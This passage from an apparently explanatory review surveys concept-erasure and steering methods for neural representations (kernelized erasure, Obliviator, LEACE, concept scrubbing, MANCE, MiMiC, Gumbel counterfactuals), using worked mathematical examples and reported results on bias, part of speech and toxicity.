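After R-LACE, a small neural network and a nonlinear support vector machine still recovered gender from the GloVe vectors more than 90% of the time. *Kernelized Concept Erasure* (Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues, including Cotterell, 2022) tried to extend the game to nonlinear predictors. It used kernels, functions that measure the similarity of two vectors as if each had first been expanded into a longer list of features, such as products of coordinates. A linear predictor on those features is a nonlinear predictor on the original vectors. The method plays the R-LACE game in the expanded space, then trains a neural network to produce ordinary vectors whose features match the projected ones as closely as possible.

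This worked fairly well against a predictor with the same kernel. With a polynomial kernel, for example, accuracy at predicting gender dropped from above 99% to 59% on average. But a predictor using a polynomial kernel with different settings still reached 98%, and a neural network with one hidden layer reached 97% whichever kernel the erasure had used. The researchers had hypothesised that a single kernel would capture gender completely, but they found none that did, and they called exhaustive nonlinear erasure an open problem.

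Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) explain the failure in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*. Kernelized erasure stops linear predictors in one expanded space, but a predictor can still use nonlinear patterns within that space. Their method, Obliviator, trains a series of neural encoders to reduce a measure of statistical dependence between the vectors and the concept. For suitable kernels, this measure is zero only when the two are independent. They report that Obliviator protects against nonlinear classifiers and keeps more task accuracy than earlier methods at every level of erasure, though stronger erasure still reduces accuracy. The dependence is estimated from a finite sample, so a low value does not prove independence. Obliviator also lacks the single projection that made R-LACE's changes small and easy to inspect.

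### What guardedness guarantees

*Null It Out* called vectors guarded against a class of predictors if none of them beats guessing the most common label. Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell (2022), in *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications*, restate this in bits, using V-information. A function $h$ guards the vectors $X$ against a concept $Z$, to within $\varepsilon$, if

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(h(X) \to Z) < \varepsilon.$$

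For log-linear guardedness, $\mathcal{V}$ is the family of log-linear models, which include logistic regression and its multiclass version, the softmax classifier. "Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications" then examines whether another log-linear classifier, trained after gender is erased to predict something else, such as professions, could still reveal gender through its predictions.

If the vectors are guarded, a later linear classifier that only answers yes or no cannot reveal gender. Its answer depends on which side of a boundary the vector lies. Anyone guessing gender from that answer can say "woman" on one side and "man" on the other, or give the same guess on both. Either way, this amounts to applying a linear classifier to the vectors, so if the guesses beat chance, the vectors were not guarded.

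The proof covers only simplified models that give every answer with the same confidence, and this restriction matters. In the earlier arrangement that no straight line could separate, if the two groups of women at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and the two groups of men at (1, −1) and (−1, 1) are all equally large, the vectors are perfectly guarded in bits. But a line that separates (1, 1) from the other points classifies three of the four groups correctly, and a yes/no classifier using this line would leak some information about gender. The paper therefore gives a second definition, based on accuracy, which these points fail. Under that definition, if no linear classifier beats chance by $\varepsilon$ or more and the genders are equally common, the shares of women and men who get a "yes" can differ by at most $2\varepsilon$.

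A classifier with more than two classes can reveal the concept completely. For example, it could assign the same four groups to four professions by computing the scores $x_1 + x_2$, $-x_1 + x_2$, $-x_1 - x_2$ and $x_1 - x_2$ and picking the profession with the highest score. The women at (1, 1) get scores of 2, 0, −2 and 0, so they go to the first profession. The women at (−1, −1) go to the third, and the men go to the second and fourth, so anyone who sees the predicted profession can tell the gender with certainty. This is possible because picking the highest score is a nonlinear step, even though each score is linear. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that such a classifier exists whenever linear boundaries divide the space into regions that each contain only one value of the concept.

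They tested this on the biographies after applying R-LACE to BERT's vectors. Ordinary classifiers that chose between two professions leaked little about gender, but softmax classifiers trained to leak it did so almost completely with only 4 to 8 classes. These classes were arbitrary groupings, not real professions, so the experiment shows that a leak is possible but doesn't measure how much an ordinary profession classifier would reveal. Still, it weakens the R-LACE paper's advice to pass erased vectors only to linear classifiers, such as a network's last layer, which in a language model chooses among thousands of words.

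## LEACE: an exact formula for linear erasure

R-LACE solved the linear regression case exactly, but for classifiers it had to search for a projection and could not guarantee finding the best one. In *LEACE*, Belrose and colleagues, including Ravfogel and Cotterell, showed that the search is unnecessary. One condition on averages covers both regression and classification, and a formula gives the smallest edit that satisfies it.

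### Equal means

The central theorem is that no linear predictor can have a lower expected loss than the best constant guess if and only if every class has the same mean vector. The means are equal exactly when each coordinate of the vector has zero covariance with the label. The theorem holds for every convex loss, including squared error and cross-entropy. A loss is convex if the loss at the average of several scores is never more than the average of their losses.

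The proof in one direction is short. If the class means are equal, replacing each vector with the mean of its class doesn't change the predictor's average score for each class, because the average of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the averages. By convexity, the replacement can't increase the expected loss. But all the vectors are now identical, so the predictor gives every input the same score. The original predictor therefore did no better than a constant guess.

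For the other direction, take logistic regression with a label $z$ of 0 or 1. The best constant guess is the overall share $p$ of ones. If no linear predictor beats it, a small change in the weights cannot lower the loss, so the slope of the loss at zero weights must be zero. That slope is

$$\mathbb{E}[(p - z)\,x] = p\,\mathbb{E}[x] - \mathbb{E}[zx] = -\mathrm{Cov}(x, z).$$

The covariance is therefore zero. Since $\mathbb{E}[zx]$ is $p$ times the mean of class 1, that mean must equal the overall mean, and so must the mean of class 0.

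The condition concerns only averages. Suppose one class is always at 0, and half of the other is at −1 and half at +1. Both means are 0, so logistic regression can do no better than a constant guess. But a rule that checks whether a point is more than 0.5 from zero separates the classes perfectly. A linear classifier can also beat chance in accuracy, as in the earlier example with four groups, because accuracy is not a convex loss.

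### Whiten, project, unwhiten

A linear map erases the concept if it sends to zero every direction in which the vectors covary with the label. Many maps do this. LEACE is the map, together with a constant shift, that changes the vectors least on average:

$$r(x) = x - W^{-1} Q\, W (x - \mu), \qquad W = \Sigma^{-1/2}.$$

Here $\mu$ is the mean vector, $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the coordinates, and $Q$ is the orthogonal projection onto the directions in which the whitened vectors covary with the label. (If the data do not vary in some directions, a pseudoinverse replaces the inverse.)

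Take a concept $z$ that is −1 or +1 with equal probability, and independent noise $u$ with mean 0 and variance 1. Let the vector be $x_1 = z + u$, $x_2 = u$. The two coordinates have variances of 2 and 1 and a covariance of 1. LEACE works on them as follows:

1. Whiten the vector, so that its coordinates are uncorrelated and each has variance 1. This gives $(2z + u)/\sqrt5$ and $(2u - z)/\sqrt5$.
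2. Project out the direction that covaries with the label. The covariances with $z$ are $2/\sqrt5$ and $-1/\sqrt5$, and the component of the whitened vector along this direction is exactly $z$. Removing it leaves $u/\sqrt5$ and $2u/\sqrt5$.
3. Unwhiten the result by applying the inverse of the first step. This gives $(u, u)$.

LEACE changes only $x_1$, by $z$, so the squared change is always 1. Deleting $x_1$ also erases the concept and returns $(0, u)$, but the mean squared change is 2 because this removes the noise in $x_1$ as well. LEACE can keep that noise because $x_2$ contains it.

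This corrects an assumption behind INLP and R-LACE, which both use orthogonal projections to keep the change small. But erasure determines only which direction to delete, not the line where the points land. In the example, deletion and LEACE both slide the points along the $x_1$ axis, but deletion stops them at $x_1 = 0$, while LEACE stops them at $x_1 = x_2$, which is on average closer to where they started. LEACE's kind of projection is called oblique. LEACE is optimal for ordinary distance and for any other distance based on an inner product, such as one that measures each direction relative to the data's spread in that direction.

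### Biographies and amnesic probing

LEACE removed one direction from BERT's vectors for the biographies, which reduced a linear gender classifier to chance. It ran about a hundred times faster than R-LACE. The accuracy of a profession classifier fell from 79.3% to 77.3%, and its true-positive-rate gap between women and men fell from 0.198 to 0.084. The correlation between a profession's gap and its share of women fell from 0.867 to 0.392.

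However, when the researchers refitted the profession classifier to the erased vectors, the gap rose to 0.158, while accuracy recovered only to 78.1%. A refitted classifier can pick up other features that differ between men and women in the same profession. A new model trained on erased vectors is likely to have a gap closer to 0.158.

Belrose and colleagues also used LEACE to test whether BERT uses part of speech, repeating an amnesic probing experiment that had originally used INLP. In amnesic probing, which Yanai Elazar and colleagues introduced, the experimenter erases a concept from one layer, lets the remaining layers run, and measures how much worse the model becomes at predicting hidden words. With 18 part-of-speech tags, 20 rounds of INLP removed 360 of BERT's 768 dimensions, and a linear classifier could still predict the tags better than by always guessing the most common one.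 LEACE removed 17 dimensions, the largest number of directions in which 18 class means can differ.

The layer where erasure did the most damage depended on the method. With INLP, it was layer 6. With LEACE, BERT's predictions changed only mildly until layer 8, and the largest drop came at layer 11. INLP's peak may therefore reflect the loss of almost half the vector rather than the loss of part of speech. Linear probes read part of speech best from earlier layers, so the layer where a concept is easiest to read is not necessarily the one where erasing it matters most. But LEACE's late peak may instead occur because later layers can rebuild the linear information from nonlinear traces that LEACE leaves behind, and few layers remain after layer 11 to do so.

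### Concept scrubbing

Concept scrubbing makes this kind of recovery harder by applying LEACE at every layer. Belrose and colleagues fit the erasers one layer at a time, because each edit changes the vectors that later layers receive, and erasers fitted all at once to the unedited model might fail. They fit an eraser to the first layer's input, apply it, run the layer on the erased vectors, and fit the next eraser to the result.

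They scrubbed part of speech from Meta's LLaMA models and EleutherAI's Pythia models, using a tagging program to label about 4 million tokens for fitting and another 4 million for evaluation. As controls, they erased random subspaces of the same size and ran an older method, spectral attribute removal (SAL). Given the same vectors, SAL deletes the same directions as LEACE, but does so by orthogonal projection. The table gives each model's loss in bits per byte of text. The last column is the loss of a predictor that knows only how common each token is:

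| Model | No edit | Random erasure | LEACE | SAL | Token frequencies only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 160M | 0.90 | 0.99 | 2.79 | 3.53 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 4.69 | 2.66 |

LEACE raised LLaMA 7B's loss by 1.04 bits per byte, while random erasure had no measurable effect. This is good evidence that the model uses linearly encoded part-of-speech information. SAL raised the loss by 2.55 bits per byte, although it hides no more from a linear classifier than LEACE does. The additional 1.51 bits per byte come from damage to other information, which an experimenter using only SAL would have attributed to the loss of part-of-speech information.

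LEACE's own figures may be too high for the same reason. After scrubbing, Pythia 12B did worse than the predictor that ignores context. Removing only part of speech should not make a model do worse than having no context, so the repeated edits probably produce vectors unlike any that occurred in training. In some models, the edits made the vectors grow until the computation failed, because an oblique projection can lengthen a vector. The researchers fixed this by mixing in some of SAL's projection where necessary. Any mixture of two maps that erase the concept also erases it.

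### Leakage within groups

LEACE equalises the class means over a whole dataset. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that this can conflict with equalising them within groups.

In their main example, a hospital shares vectors computed from chest X-rays so that others can detect pneumothorax, a collapsed lung. It wants to hide whether the patient had a chest tube, which would reveal past treatment. The two are strongly associated: in their data, 88% of images with a tube show pneumothorax, compared with 11% of those without. The covariance between the vector $x$ and tube status $z$ has three parts:

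$$\mathrm{Cov}(x, z) = (1-q)\,c_0 + q\,c_1 + q(1-q)(\rho_1 - \rho_0)(\mu_1 - \mu_0).$$

Here $q$ is the share of images with pneumothorax, and the subscripts 0 and 1 denote images without and with it. Within each group, $c$ is the covariance between vector and tube status, $\rho$ is the share with a tube, and $\mu$ is the mean vector. LEACE makes the left side zero. If the mean vector still differs between the two diagnoses, the last term is not zero, so $c_0$ and $c_1$ cannot both be zero. LEACE therefore either removes the vectors' linear information about the diagnosis or leaves tube status linearly predictable among patients with the same diagnosis.

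Cotterell and colleagues used LEACE to erase tube status from the vectors of RAD-DINO, a model trained on chest X-rays. They scored classifiers by the probability that a random positive case gets a higher score than a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance. Erasure lowered a linear classifier's score for pneumothorax from 0.907 to 0.731. An attacker who knew the diagnosis could still predict tube status within diagnosis groups with a score of 0.771, down from 0.870. Much of the remaining information was nonlinear, since logistic regression reached only 0.606. Some of the linear part remained because the test used new data, and LEACE's guarantee is exact only for the data used to fit it.

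Their alternative, task-conditional LEACE, applies the same formula but erases $c_0$ and $c_1$ instead of the overall covariance. It kept the pneumothorax score at 0.865 with about the same leakage within groups (0.767). The benefit depends on a strong association. Across 85 pairs of attributes in face photographs, most of them weakly associated, the improvement was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

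The proof also supports *Null It Out*'s explanation of why the true-positive-rate gap survives erasure. Gender and profession are associated, so after perfect erasure, any linear score that helps to tell nurses from other people must differ on average between women and men among nurses, among non-nurses, or both.

Another approach is to separate the concepts before erasing one of them. Pont and Garth (2026), in *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations*, measure the interference between two concepts by how much harder one becomes to predict after LEACE removes the other. They train a transformation to reduce this interference. Applying it before existing erasure methods raised accuracy on the subgroup with the lowest accuracy by an average of 21.89 points, with comparable leakage.

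### Erasing nonlinear traces

Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026), in *MANCE*, measured how well nonlinear predictors can still recover a concept after LEACE. They tried to erase gender, sycophancy and safety from the middle layers of 13 language models. After LEACE, a newly trained neural network still predicted the concept 18 to 19 percentage points better than always guessing the most common label, averaged over the 39 combinations of model and concept.

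Their method, MANCE, trains a small neural network to predict the concept and uses its gradient to find the direction in which to move each vector. It keeps only the part of this direction that lies along the directions in which the vector's nearest unedited neighbours vary. The idea is that real vectors occupy a thin region of the space, and that moving a vector out of this region damages other information. Every eight rounds, MANCE trains a new network to find what remains of the concept. The strongest version, MANCE++, first applies LEACE and a second formula that removes the largest differences between the classes' covariances.

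When the researchers allowed accuracy on a control concept, such as profession, to drop by up to 3 points, MANCE++ reduced average leakage to 0.0 points and met that limit in 37 of the 39 combinations. A version that could move vectors in any direction left 9.8 points of leakage and met the limit in only 30, so restricting movement to natural directions matters. MANCE takes about eight minutes, while LEACE takes seconds.

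Unlike LEACE, MANCE has no theorem guaranteeing erasure. It was tested against one kind of small neural network, similar to those it trains against, and another predictor might recover more of the concept. Belrose and colleagues had conjectured that nobody can block every nonlinear predictor without destroying other information, unless they know in detail how the data arose. In the worst case, a vector could contain the concept in encrypted form. The results for MANCE are compatible with this conjecture, and so is a report from the research company d_model. The company had language-model agents invent erasure algorithms and found that the algorithms beat LEACE against nonlinear probes with equally targeted edits.

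### From erasing to steering

Erasure is the wrong tool for some purposes. A model that can no longer distinguish toxic text from harmless text may produce more toxic text. In *Representation Surgery* (2024), which Cotterell co-wrote, Singh, Ravfogel and colleagues therefore adapt the theory behind LEACE to steering. They leave the vectors of the target class (harmless text) unchanged and look for the smallest affine change (a linear map plus a shift) that gives the source class (toxic text) the same mean as the target class.

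The answer is to add the difference between the two class means to every source vector:

$$s(x) = x + \mu_{\text{target}} - \mu_{\text{source}}.$$

The average change has to equal this difference, and any variation around the average would add to the mean squared change. Practitioners were already steering models with such vectors, and the result gives a justification for doing so. Unlike LEACE, the method requires knowing which class each vector belongs to. For toxicity, Singh and colleagues steered the vectors that were closer to the toxic mean than to the harmless one.

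Matching the means does nothing when they already agree, as in the example with one class at 0 and the other at −1 and +1. A second version, MiMiC, matches the covariances too. In one dimension, if the source has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 and the target has mean 3 and standard deviation 2, matching only the means maps $x$ to $x + 3$, and MiMiC maps it to $2x + 3$.

When the profession classifier was trained on BERT's edited vectors for the biographies, LEACE lowered the true-positive-rate gap from 0.155 to 0.137, the shift of means lowered it to 0.141, and MiMiC lowered it to 0.093. MiMiC also lowered accuracy by 1.4 points. Much of the bias left after the shift of means was evidently in the covariances. When GPT-2 large continued harmless prompts, the toxicity rate fell from 25% to 16% with the shift and 9% with MiMiC. The best specialised method reached 2%, but it requires additional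 training. Both edits also made the text somewhat less fluent, as measured with a larger model.

### What else an edit changes

A language model draws each token at random, so two runs differ even without an edit, which makes it hard to see what an edit changes in a particular text. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues, 2024), again co-authored by Cotterell, solves this by reusing the same randomness before and after the edit.

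The method adds a random number from the Gumbel distribution to the model's score for each possible next token and picks the token with the highest total. This selects each token with exactly the probability the model assigns to it. Suppose "Paris" and "Rome" have scores of 3 and 1, and their random numbers are 0.2 and 0.9. The totals are 3.2 and 1.9, so the model writes "Paris". If an edit swaps the scores, the same random numbers give totals of 1.2 and 3.9, and the model writes "Rome". For a text that already exists, the method samples random numbers that would have given each of its tokens the highest total.

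The researchers took the first five words of 500 Wikipedia sentences, had the original model continue them, and generated the counterpart from the edited model. The edits had nothing to do with these sentences, so ideally the text would stay the same. The most precise edits used MEMIT, which alters a stored fact by changing some of the model's weights. Edits that placed the Louvre in Rome or koalas in New Zealand still changed about 10–15% of the text. Instruction tuning, steering gender with MiMiC and steering towards honesty all changed more.

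MEMIT was also unreliable at changing the fact it was meant to edit. Of 75 texts that placed the Louvre in Paris, only 54.6% had counterparts that moved it to Rome. Some counterparts also changed other details. In one, the museum's founder changed from Bernard le Gendre to Pope Hadrian, and the founding date from 1308 to 1108.

Part of the difference accumulates as the model generates text, because one changed token alters the context for every later token. The distances also depend on drawing tokens with Gumbel noise, since another sampling method could leave each text's probability unchanged but pair the text with a different counterpart.
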